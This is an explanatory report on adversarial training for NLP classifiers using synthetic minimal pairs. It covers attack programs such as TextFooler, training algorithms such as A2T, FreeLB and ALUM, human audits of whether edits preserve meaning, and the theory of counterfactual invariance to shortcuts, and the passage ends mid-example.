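# Adversarial training with synthetic minimal pairs as a route to environment-independent NLP models

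## What the method is and the two aims it serves

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs altered to make it fail. In natural language processing (NLP), the altered input is usually a sentence or short document with a few words or characters changed, and the model learns from both the original and the altered copy. Researchers have applied the method to text since the mid-2010s, partly to raise scores on standard tests and partly in the hope that models will keep working on text from new sources.

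*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, misclassifying a film review after one word was changed. The classifier, built on the 2018 language model BERT, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", it labelled the phrase negative with 100% confidence, although the phrase was still praise.

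The "Spotless" phrase is an adversarial example, an edited input that keeps its meaning and correct label but changes the model's prediction. Suppose a model *f* correctly predicts the label *y* of a text *x*, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*. An edited copy *x′* is an adversarial example if its correct label is still *y* but *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. The original and the copy form a label-preserving pair, two slightly different texts with the same correct label, whether or not the model classifies both correctly. The pair is "minimal" because its members differ so little, and "synthetic" when a program wrote the copy.

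Adversarial training is training on inputs altered to raise the model's loss, with the original labels kept. Loss measures how wrong a model's outputs are, and ordinary training lowers it. In the simplest version, which *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) calls "vanilla", a program generates an adversarial example from an original text and the model trains on both. The program searches the perturbation set, which is all the edits it is allowed to make, for one that makes the current model perform worse. Ordinary data augmentation also adds altered copies, but without checking how they affect the model's performance.

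The method depends on each edit preserving the label, since an edit that changes it puts an error in the training data. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that text has no equivalent of an image change too small to see. Two different strings of words are always distinguishable, so somebody has to decide which differences count. Programs use automatic similarity scores to decide, and bad edits get through. TextFooler, the attack program behind the "Spotless" example, turned praise for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which a classifier could arguably be right to call negative.

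Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, gives an example from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A sentence about a kid in a red hat running entails that a kid is running but not that a girl is running, so swapping "kid" for "girl" in the second sentence changes the correct label from entailment to neutral. The same swap in a film review would seldom change whether the review is positive or negative. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage changes what the passage says but not the correct answer to a question about it. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) therefore treats preserving meaning and preserving the label as separate properties. It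 also distinguishes both from deliberately changing the correct label, which produces label-changing, or counterfactual, pairs.

A longer review seems to expose a different weakness. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) changed "quite honestly" to "utterly frankly" and "probably" to "presumably" in a favourable film review. The classifier's output went from positive at 78% confidence to negative at 59.9%. The first classifier failed to treat "spotless" as praise, whereas the second classifier's output depended partly on "probably", a word that expresses little about a film's quality. Training on the first pair could simply teach the model a synonym. Training on the second might teach it to ignore filler words, or it might only teach it that "presumably" behaves like "probably", so that it still gives too much weight to both.

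### Shortcuts and environments

Models give weight to irrelevant words when those words happen to correlate with one label in the training data. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label there but not reliably elsewhere. Researchers also use the terms spurious correlations, dataset bias and annotation artifacts for much the same thing.

In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with a hypothetical medical research centre that wants a model to detect a diagnosis from the text of patient records. The records come from several hospitals, which differ in how common the condition is and in how staff write. One hospital might specialise in the condition and also open every record with the same boilerplate. A model trained on the pooled records can use the boilerplate to identify the hospital, and the hospital to predict the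 likely diagnosis. Within any one hospital, the boilerplate doesn't help predict the diagnosis because it appears on the records of patients with and without the condition.

For example, suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of records, and 80% of the patients at A have the condition, compared with 20% at B. A model that answers "yes" to records with A's boilerplate and "no" to records with B's is right 80% of the time without using any clinical facts. If hospital C adopts A's boilerplate but only 10% of its patients have the condition, the same model is right on only 10% of C's records. A second model that uses only the clinical facts and is right on 75% of records at every hospital would be slightly less accurate than the first at A and B, but much more accurate at C.

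Each hospital is an environment, a source of data with its own relation between shortcuts and labels. Phrases that state clinical facts are core cues, features that bear on the correct label wherever the text comes from. The second model's rule is environment-independent because it stays equally valid when the relation between boilerplate and diagnosis changes. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on new records from A and B, the hospitals that supplied the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on records from a different source, such as C.

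Real datasets contain shortcuts of the same kind. Feder and colleagues note that in NLI data written by paid crowdworkers, negation words go with the label "contradiction", a link that does not hold in text produced under more natural conditions. The environment here is a writing task rather than a place. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the link to how the annotators worked, since they often just negated a sentence when asked to write one that contradicted it.

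A cue can shift between sources without being a shortcut. In an example from Feder and colleagues, "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but it bears directly on the verdict in reviews of both. Vocabulary and subject matter also change between sources, so accuracy on new data can drop because the text is unfamiliar or because a shortcut no longer works. A gain on new data therefore does not by itself show which problem the training fixed.

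### Two aims, and why one does not show the other

One aim of adversarial training is to score better on familiar test data. The altered copies are meant to act as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training examples. The other aim is to learn a rule that still holds when the environment changes. Training on texts that share a label but differ in incidental wording should, in theory, stop the model from relying on that wording.

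For the research centre, the ideal label-preserving pair would be one patient's record written in the house styles of two hospitals, with the diagnosis unchanged. The formal account of invariance begins with roughly the same idea. A program that swaps synonyms instead changes whichever words most affect the model's output, within the limits of its perturbation set, and may never touch the boilerplate. So the second aim, unlike the first, also requires that what the model learns from these edits carry over to the shortcut in the data.

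Success at the first aim does not show whether that happened. Test records from A and B carry the same link between boilerplate and diagnosis as the training records, so exploiting the link improves a model's score. If adversarial training raises the score on those records, the model may have overfitted less, learned some synonyms, or started using the boilerplate more consistently, and the score does not distinguish these explanations. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) makes the general point that a model relying on superficial cues can do well on average if the cues hold most of the time.

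The two aims can conflict. In the invented example, replacing the boilerplate rule with the clinical one lowers the score by five points at A and B and raises it by sixty-five at C. A lower in-distribution score therefore doesn't show that the training failed at its second aim.

Resistance to attack can also be measured, but it is easily mistaken for environment-independence. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which an attack changes a correct prediction, so lower is better for the model. Because the attacks edit familiar text, a model could withstand every synonym swap in the perturbation set and still base its diagnosis on the letterhead. Wang and colleagues call edited test data a synthetic shift and data from a new source a natural one, and in 2021 they judged the transfer of robustness between the two relatively underexplored. Li and colleagues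 treat attacks, new domains and known dataset biases as varieties of one problem, a change in the distribution of inputs. That grouping is reasonable, but it does not justify inferring success on one from success on another.

### From images to text

The method began with images. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found that imperceptible changes to an image could alter a classifier's output, but finding such changes took slow optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made training on them practical by computing once how the loss responds to each pixel, then moving every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. They sought both lower test error and resistance to attack. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised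 Text Classification*, shifted the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. This is an embedding-space perturbation and produces no edited text, whereas an input-space perturbation changes the characters or words themselves. Because the shifted numbers correspond to no word that an attacker could type, Miyato and colleagues gave up the goal of defence and proposed the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier". A year later Jia and Liang edited actual passages, mainly to test models, though they also tried retraining on the results. They took a passage stating that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38 and added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a model switched its answer from Elway to Dean. Jia and Liang called this failure to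 register a difference that matters overstability, as opposed to the oversensitivity that the "Spotless" example shows. The synonym-swapping attacks on film reviews followed in 2018 and 2019.

Two other techniques share only the word "adversarial" with this one. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) trains a model to form internal features from which a second classifier cannot identify the source of an input. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trains a generator of artificial data against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data.

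### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of public datasets. The sizes and average lengths below are from Jin and colleagues; other researchers often train on smaller samples.

| Dataset | Task | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment | Whole film reviews, about 215 words each; 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing |
| MR (also called Rotten Tomatoes) | Sentiment | Short extracts from film reviews, about 20 words each; some 9,000 for training |
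| Yelp | Sentiment | Customer reviews of businesses, about 152 words each; one or two stars count as negative, four or five as positive |
| SNLI | NLI | About 570,000 sentence pairs based on image captions |
| MNLI (MultiNLI) | NLI | About 433,000 training pairs; the collection spans ten genres, among them fiction and government reports |
| HANS | NLI | Template-built test pairs on which word overlap misleads: the second sentence reuses words from the first but often does not follow from it |
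| GLUE | Mixed | A benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, MNLI among them |

Researchers can turn several of these into out-of-distribution tests by training on one and testing on another with the same task, such as IMDB and then Yelp, or SNLI and then MNLI. Yoo and Qi measure this cross-domain accuracy separately from standard accuracy. Switching datasets changes the topic, length and style of the text at once. HANS tests for one known shortcut, which is answering "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words. For example, "The baker followed the tailor" and "The tailor followed the baker" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. A HANS score is therefore easier to interpret than a cross-domain score, but it covers only that shortcut.

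## How the pairs are made and used in training

Yoo and Qi, following Morris and colleagues, divide a program that writes adversarial examples into a transformation that changes the text, a search that chooses which of the many possible changes to try, and constraints that reject any that spoil the sentence. In the "Spotless" example, the transformation replaced a word with a near-synonym, the search selected "Perfect" as the word to replace, and the constraints accepted "Spotless" as close enough in meaning. The transformation and the constraints together define the perturbation set, and the search determines which of its members the program finds.

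Most of the programs in this report swap synonyms, but others misspell words, insert or delete them, or paraphrase whole sentences. Constraints on these changes can preserve meaning or grammar, limit the number of characters changed, or keep the text from looking altered. Morris and colleagues illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar, and "Am I gonna compare thee" looks suspicious because Shakespeare never used "gonna". Training pairs mainly need the constraint on meaning, because a wrong label does more harm than clumsy wording.

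The number of candidate edits grows exponentially with the length of the text. If a text has *N* words and each has *M* possible substitutes, there are *M* + 1 choices for each word, including leaving it unchanged. Excluding the original, that gives (*M* + 1)^*N* − 1 edited texts. With five substitutes per word, a 10-word text has 6^10 − 1 = 60,466,175 edited versions, and a 20-word extract, about the average length in the MR dataset, has roughly 3.7 quadrillion.

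No program can run a model on all of these, so attacks follow rules of thumb. TextFooler uses a greedy search, which ranks the words by how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops when each is deleted, then replaces them in that order until the prediction changes. GeneticAttack, the program that changed "probably" to "presumably" in the film review, uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of edited texts and recombines the most damaging ones. Morris and colleagues compared the two searches on 1,000 MR texts under the same constraints. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search fooled BERT on 95.0% of texts and the greedy search on 91.1%, but the genetic search needed about 3,226 model queries per text, compared with 77 for the greedy search. Under much stricter constraints, the success rates fell to 12.0% and 10.6%. The constraints therefore mattered far more than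 the search method, and a researcher who needs thousands of training pairs has little reason to use the slower search.

### The A2T algorithm

Even a greedy search is slow when a program must repeat it across a training set. Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", to make the pairs more cheaply. It works as follows:

1. Train the model for one ordinary epoch, meaning one pass through the original data.
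2. Shuffle the training texts and take the first. Rank its words by how strongly the loss responds to each word's embedding.
3. Starting from the top of the ranking, replace words one at a time with near neighbours from a set of "counter-fitted" embeddings.
4. Reject a replacement if it changes the part of speech, or if a similarity model scores the edited text as too far from the original.
5. Keep the edited text once the model misclassifies it. If no edit succeeds, skip the text. Continue until the edited texts number 20% of the training set or the originals run out.
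6. Train for one epoch on the originals and the edited texts together, then return to step 2. Stop after three such epochs.

The ranking in step 2 uses the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each number in an embedding moved slightly. A word's importance is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over its embedding, or ‖∇L‖₁. One forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, give scores for every word at once. TextFooler reruns the model for each deleted word, which takes about 215 runs for an average IMDB review.

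The embeddings in step 3 need adjusting because ordinary embeddings place words that occur in similar contexts close together, even opposites like "good" and "bad". Counter-fitting pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. For the check in step 4, A2T uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that needs about a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's similarity model.

In step 6, training lowers the sum

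*L*(*x*, *y*) + *αL*(*x′*, *y*),

where *x′* is the edited copy and *y* the original's label. The number *α* sets the weight of the copies, and Yoo and Qi set it to 1. The formula suggests that every text has a partner, but in any one epoch at most about one original in five does. The copies also go out of date. The program finds them before the epoch begins, by attacking a model that the epoch then changes. Image researchers commonly make new adversarial examples for every mini-batch, the small group of inputs behind each update. Yoo and Qi judged this impractical for text because the attack's helper models and the model in training compete for the same memory.

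A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, and TextFooler took 17,268. TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760, so the ranking alone accounted for about three-quarters of the time saved. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews. At these speeds, attacking 20% of them, or 4,000, would take A2T more than six and a half hours and TextFooler about nineteen, not counting the extra reviews needed to make up for failed attacks. The program repeats the attacks before each adversarial epoch, although several processors can share the work.

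If a hospital's boilerplate drives the prediction, its words may well rank high, but replacing them with synonyms does not hide the hospital's identity. The program can change "regarding" to "concerning", but a hospital's name has no synonym, and the model can still recognise the hospital from a letterhead with one word swapped.

### Shifting embeddings instead of words

Training in embedding space avoids the search over words altogether. Embeddings are numerical, so the gradient directly gives a direction in which to move them. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, chose this route partly because they saw no reliable way to make label-preserving word swaps without human evaluation. They write the embeddings of a whole text as *X*, the shift as *δ* and the model with parameters *θ* as *f*, and set out to solve

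min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*X* + *δ*), *y*) ].

The inner maximum is the highest loss that a shift of length at most *ε* can cause. In the outer minimization, training adjusts the model to keep that loss low.

An inner loop approximates the maximum. It starts from a small random shift, computes the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to *δ*, and takes a step of fixed length *η* uphill:

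*δ* ← Π(*δ* + *ηg*/‖*g*‖).

The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the shift *δ* back within the limit if a step takes it too far. Suppose the limit is 1 and a step leaves *δ* at (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5. Projection divides both numbers by 1.5, giving (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, but the arithmetic is the same. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, although the inner loop uses gradient ascent to increase the loss.

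An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass, while the loop takes *K* of each. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that yields the slopes for *δ* can also yield the slopes for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. The standard method discards the parameter slopes from the intermediate steps. FreeLB averages them over all *K* steps and makes a single update at the end, as if it had trained on a batch *K* times as large that contained shifts of several sizes. An earlier "free" method updated the parameters at every step, so each shift had been computed for a model that had since changed. FreeLB still needs all *K* forward and backward passes, and it raised GLUE scores modestly.

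The method assumes that a small enough shift does not change the correct label, and nobody can check this by reading *X* + *δ*, because it corresponds to no text. Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than a text-based one, since it can make changes that no choice of words could produce. This is true only if the limit *ε* is large enough to allow word swaps too. For example, deleting a hospital's letterhead changes many embeddings by a large amount, so the result may fall outside the limit if *ε* is small.

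Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, changed what the inner loop tries to maximise. Their algorithm, ALUM, uses virtual adversarial training, which compares the model's output on the shifted embeddings with its own output on the clean text. With *x* now standing for the text's embeddings, training lowers

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *α* max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*x*)).

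The first term is the ordinary loss against the label. The second term uses the clean prediction *f*(*x*) in place of the label. The loop has to start from a random shift because at *δ* = 0 the two outputs are identical, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction.

Liu and colleagues preferred this version because labels can be wrong or too narrow. BERT learns in pre-training by filling in hidden words. If the hidden word was "superb", then "excellent" is marked wrong even though it fits just as well, and adversarial training on that label would reinforce the mistake. The model's own prediction can assign probability to both words. Liu and colleagues set *α* to 10 for pre-training and 1 for fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task. With a single step in the inner loop, each update took about 1.5 times as long as a standard one.

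### The consistency loss

The second term in ALUM's formula is a consistency loss, a penalty on the difference between a model's outputs for the two members of a pair. There, one member is a shifted set of embeddings. The same penalty can compare a text with an edited copy:

*L*(*x*, *y*) + *λD*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*)).

Here *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and *λ* sets its weight. A common choice for *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the outputs match.

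Training on labelled copies, as A2T does, rewards correct predictions on both texts, while a consistency loss rewards similar outputs. Suppose one model gives the correct label 99% probability on an original review and 60% on its copy, and a second model gives it 60% on both. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. On this pair it totals 0.01 + 0.51 = 0.52 for the first model and 1.02 for the second, so training on labelled copies favours the first. The divergence between the outputs is about 0.46 for the first model and zero for the second. A consistency loss therefore penalises any change in output caused by the edit, whether or not the model is right. A model that gave every text the same output would minimise the consistency loss, so the formula also includes the ordinary loss.

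The consistency penalty needs no label for the copy, so researchers can also apply it to unlabelled text, and some have trained chat models with a version of it. If an edit changes the correct label, training on the copy with its original label teaches the model the wrong answer, and the consistency penalty teaches it to ignore a difference that matters. Neither method directly penalises a cue that both members of a pair share. If both copies of a patient's record carry the same letterhead, a model can predict the diagnosis from the letterhead and still give the same answer for both.

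### Training on every substitution at once

A2T trains on the worst edits its search finds, but a better search might find worse ones. Certified training tries to cover the whole perturbation set. Robin Jia and three colleagues proposed a version for word substitutions in 2019, which Yoo and Qi outline. It replaces each word's embedding with a box large enough to hold the word and all its permitted substitutes. If one number in the embedding is 0.8 for "great", 0.9 for "superb" and 0.3 for "fine", the box runs from 0.3 to 0.9 along that dimension. A technique called interval bound propagation carries the boxes through the model layer by layer and calculates limits on the possible outputs. Training then pushes the model to keep the correct prediction throughout the final box. When this succeeds, it establishes without a search that no combination of the listed substitutes can change the prediction.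 The boxes also contain points that match no text, so the limits are wider than necessary and the model may fail the test on texts it would classify correctly. The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes. It doesn't cover a letterhead that the list cannot alter, and if the list wrongly treats "fine" as equal to "superb", the model must ignore the difference to pass the test.

### Whether the edits preserve meaning

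For several years researchers mostly relied on automatic similarity scores to filter out edits that change the label. Morris and colleagues used human judges instead. They asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, because earlier studies had often asked whether the two texts were "similar", which invites a yes whenever only a few words differ. Judges answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the proposed threshold was an average of 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Judges shown a mixture of real and edited MR extracts told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

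Morris and colleagues then used human judgements to tighten TextFooler's thresholds. TextFooler had accepted a substitute if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word's, where 1 means identical direction. They raised this threshold to 0.9, set a threshold of 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar check. The ratings rose to about 4, but the attack mostly stopped working.

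| Dataset | Meaning rating, original constraints | Meaning rating, strict constraints | Attack success, original constraints | Attack success, strict constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-level threshold reduced the attack's success rate the most. Without it, success on IMDB rose back to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence-level threshold and 15.0% without the grammar check. Much of BERT's apparent fragility thus came from swaps that people would not accept as synonyms. However, the strict version also produced far fewer adversarial examples for training. From the same 9,595 MR texts, it produced 825, compared with 7,382 from the original TextFooler.

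An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label, so these ratings overstate the number of wrong labels. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, a 2023 study, measured labels directly by asking 378 people to classify texts as positive or negative. They gave the correct label to 71.86% of the adversarial examples and 88.78% of the originals. Since people also misread some of the originals, the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error on adversarial examples. That is still a lot of bad labels for a training set, and the rate varied widely between attacks. Four of the nine attacks showed no significant difference from the originals, while each of the other five produced misleading labels more than a quarter of the time.

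Substitutes from a masked language model are especially risky. A model such as BERT learns to predict a hidden word from its surroundings, so it produces words that fit the sentence. Both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit after "the acting was". Yoo and Qi, who built a variant of A2T that takes its substitutes from BERT, describe a tradeoff between fluency and meaning, in which counter-fitted embeddings can produce a true synonym that reads badly in context, while a masked language model produces a word that reads well but may mean the opposite.

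*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports how human judges rated the edits made by an attack of this kind. They found that 7% of the edited texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning had given the attack's edits an average of 0.84 out of 1 on the same fact-checking task and the same type of target model. The attack could also delete words, which Fazla and colleagues suspect explains much of the nonsense, and nearly all the texts the judges saw came from attacks on a model that had already had adversarial training. The judges' figures are therefore close to a worst case, but they show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that an edit keeps the original meaning.

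### Why successful attacks contain so many bad edits

Poor synonyms are only part of the problem. An attack keeps edits that change the model's prediction, but a good model's prediction should change when an edit changes the correct label. Suppose a program makes 1,000 edits, of which 100 are bad because they change the correct label. An accurate classifier might change its answer on 90 of these and, wrongly, on 10% of the 900 valid edits, which is another 90. Bad edits would then make up half of the attack's apparent successes, though they are only a tenth of all edits. If training then halves the classifier's mistakes on valid edits, the bad share of the successes rises to two-thirds. As adversarial training improves the classifier, it can therefore add a larger share of bad edits to its own training data.

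*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) gives a small example of how tuning a model to fool a classifier can lead it to change the correct label. A paraphrasing model kept the correct label in every case that reviewers sampled, but in only 59% after its developers tuned it to fool a classifier of financial news. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people edited reviews by hand to mislead a classifier, and only 58% of the successful edits kept the original sentiment. In an example from *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks, a program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which changed the sentiment of the text and made the classifier's new answer correct.

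Yoo and Qi suspect that the effect also distorts comparisons between models. RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, looked more vulnerable than BERT to the masked-language-model attack. They suggest that RoBERTa more often gave the right answer when an edit had changed the true label, and that the attack counted those right answers as failures.

### Edits written by large language models

Large language models write better paraphrases than a table of synonyms does, and recent audits found that ordinary rewording mostly preserves meaning. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), annotators found that 319 of 328 reworded instructions (97.3%) kept the task's meaning. The remaining risk was archaic synonyms, such as "love apple" and "cackleberry". In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), people checked about 1,250 pairs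 of mathematical and factual questions that an automatic filter had judged equivalent, and they agreed with the filter in more than 92% of cases on every dataset.

How often a rewrite keeps the original meaning depends on the instructions given to the model. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had four NLP researchers judge rewrites of 282 scientific claims. They accepted 81.8% overall, ranging from 74.5% when the model polished a claim to impress reviewers to 90.0% when it inserted one decorative word. The researchers agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but often disagreed about which claims had changed. One cautious rewrite put "approximately" before an exact 46.6%, and careful readers could disagree about whether that changes the meaning.

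The share of edits judged valid also depends on what the judges must decide. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) counted an edit as valid if it left the expected answer unchanged and removed nothing needed to reach it, and 99.8% of the cases they checked passed. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) had a language model decide whether two texts meant the same, and only 74% of changes to individual words passed, compared with 100% of changes to formatting. Both collections include typos and split words, so the stricter question in *perturber* probably accounts for part of the gap. The rate of typos matters too. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), the share of prompts that kept both their meaning and their key information fell from 91.7% to 70.8% as the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

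The edits most relevant to removing shortcuts come from *UNMASK* (2026). Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o a text containing a known shortcut, such as a negation word in an NLI pair, and asked for a minimal edit that removed the shortcut and kept the label. Code checked that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. If either check failed, GPT-4o received the reason and tried again. Confidence that the label survived depends on the second model's check. The procedure selects edits for removing the cue, whatever the classifier predicts, so it avoids the selection effect that spoils many adversarial examples. It also edits the shortcut itself, which a synonym swapper may never do. But a person or another program must identify the shortcut first.

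Most of these audits concern edits not optimised to fool a model. When researchers do optimise them, the edits can again change a text's meaning. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared two ways of rewriting abstracts to get higher scores from an automatic reviewer. Rewrites made without any constraint on meaning often changed the original meaning, while constrained ones preserved it about as well as plain paraphrases.

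The constraint is now often another language model acting as judge, but such judges can miss a change of meaning when the text around it is also reworded. This matters when choosing between minimal edits and free paraphrases. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, for example turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four language models judged each passage twice, once with only that change and once after another model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. Wrong approvals rose by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved 12 of 73 passages with only the planted change and 60 of 77 after the rewording. In one case it approved a reworded passage while describing the change from "often" to "always" as minor. The rewording may have introduced further changes of meaning, but that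 would have given the judges more reason to reject the passages.

Giving the judges a short checklist that covered certainty, frequency, scope and similar points cut wrong approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points. Kaliutau did not test how many sound paraphrases the checklist would also reject. Changing "often" to "always" seldom matters for sentiment, but it can change the label in NLI, since a sentence about some streams does not entail one about all streams. If a judge misses such changes in a full paraphrase but catches most of them in a one-word edit, that is a practical reason to keep the pairs minimal.

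## Theory: when training on pairs removes a shortcut

For the medical research centre, the ideal pair was one patient's record in the house styles of two hospitals. In causal notation, let *Y* be the diagnosis, *Z* the hospital and *X* the text of the record. Feder and colleagues write *X*(*z*) for the record that hospital *z* would have produced for the same patient with the same diagnosis. Only one of these records exists for each patient. The others are counterfactual, meaning that they would have been written if *Z* had been different.

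Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), call a model *f* counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*,

apart from exceptions with probability zero. The condition concerns the model's output on each individual record and says nothing about accuracy. A model that answers "no" to every record satisfies it, so a useful model must also predict well. The condition also applies only to the chosen *Z*, so a synonym pair in one hospital's style cannot test it.

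### What invariance looks like in ordinary data

Most datasets contain no counterfactual pairs, so Veitch and colleagues derived a statistical pattern that every invariant model must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

In hospital records the label causes the text, because a doctor reaches a diagnosis and then writes it up. An invariant model's output is then independent of *Z* given *Y*, which means that among patients with the same diagnosis, its outputs have the same distribution at every hospital. Its outputs can still differ between hospitals overall. Suppose the earlier model that uses only clinical facts is right on 75% of patients with the condition and 75% of those without. At hospital A, where 80% of patients have the condition, it predicts the condition for 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of records. At hospital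 B, where 20% have it, it does so for 35%. A penalty that forced these two rates to be equal would push the model to discard clinical evidence.

For product reviews with "helpful" votes, the text causes the label, since readers vote after reading. An invariant model uses only the part of the text that the review's sentiment, *Z*, does not influence, so its output is independent of *Z* overall. Requiring independence among reviews with the same number of votes would be a mistake. Suppose book reviewers are more cheerful than other reviewers, and readers of book reviews vote more freely. A cheerful review with many votes may then have them because it is about a book, so it is less likely to be well written than a gloomy review with as many votes. A model that measured only writing quality would score the cheerful reviews in that group lower, even though it ignored sentiment. The rule for this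 causal direction also assumes that the reviews were not selected by a criterion that depends on both votes and sentiment.

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for departing from each signature. In one test, they attached extra letters to "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews so that the letters correlated with the rating. When they switched the letters, the model trained with the penalty that matched the causal direction changed its prediction on as few as 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the other penalty. In a test with unaltered training reviews, the mismatched penalty made a model more sensitive to swapped sentiment adjectives. On MNLI, where negation words correlate with the "contradiction" label, the matching penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation but slightly reduced overall accuracy.

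A model can show the right signature without being invariant. For example, a model could answer "yes" to even-numbered patients in hospital A's style and to odd-numbered patients in hospital B's style. It answers "yes" half the time at both hospitals, so its output is independent of the hospital, yet rewriting any record in the other style reverses the answer. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, construct a case of this kind from two coin tosses and prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a non-constant yes-or-no model gives the same answer to a text and its counterfactual. The signature can also hold by accident when the training data lacks some values of *Z* or when the causal model leaves out a common cause.

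Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that *Z* does not influence. If *Z* influences all of them, only a constant function is invariant. This could be a problem for clinical records, since text is discrete and house style could affect every sentence. But "almost all" refers to causal models chosen without regard to meaning, and language may be one of the exceptions because many phrasings state the same clinical fact.

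Veitch and colleagues point out that training on actual counterfactual pairs avoids the gap between the signature and the invariance, because it directly compares the model's outputs on the two texts. The problem is then to obtain pairs that vary the right thing.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and each text contains a core cue and a shortcut. The core cue agrees with the correct label 80% of the time in every environment. The shortcut agrees 90% of the time in the training environment, 50% in a neutral one and 10% in a reversed one. The two cues are independent given the label, so one being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong.

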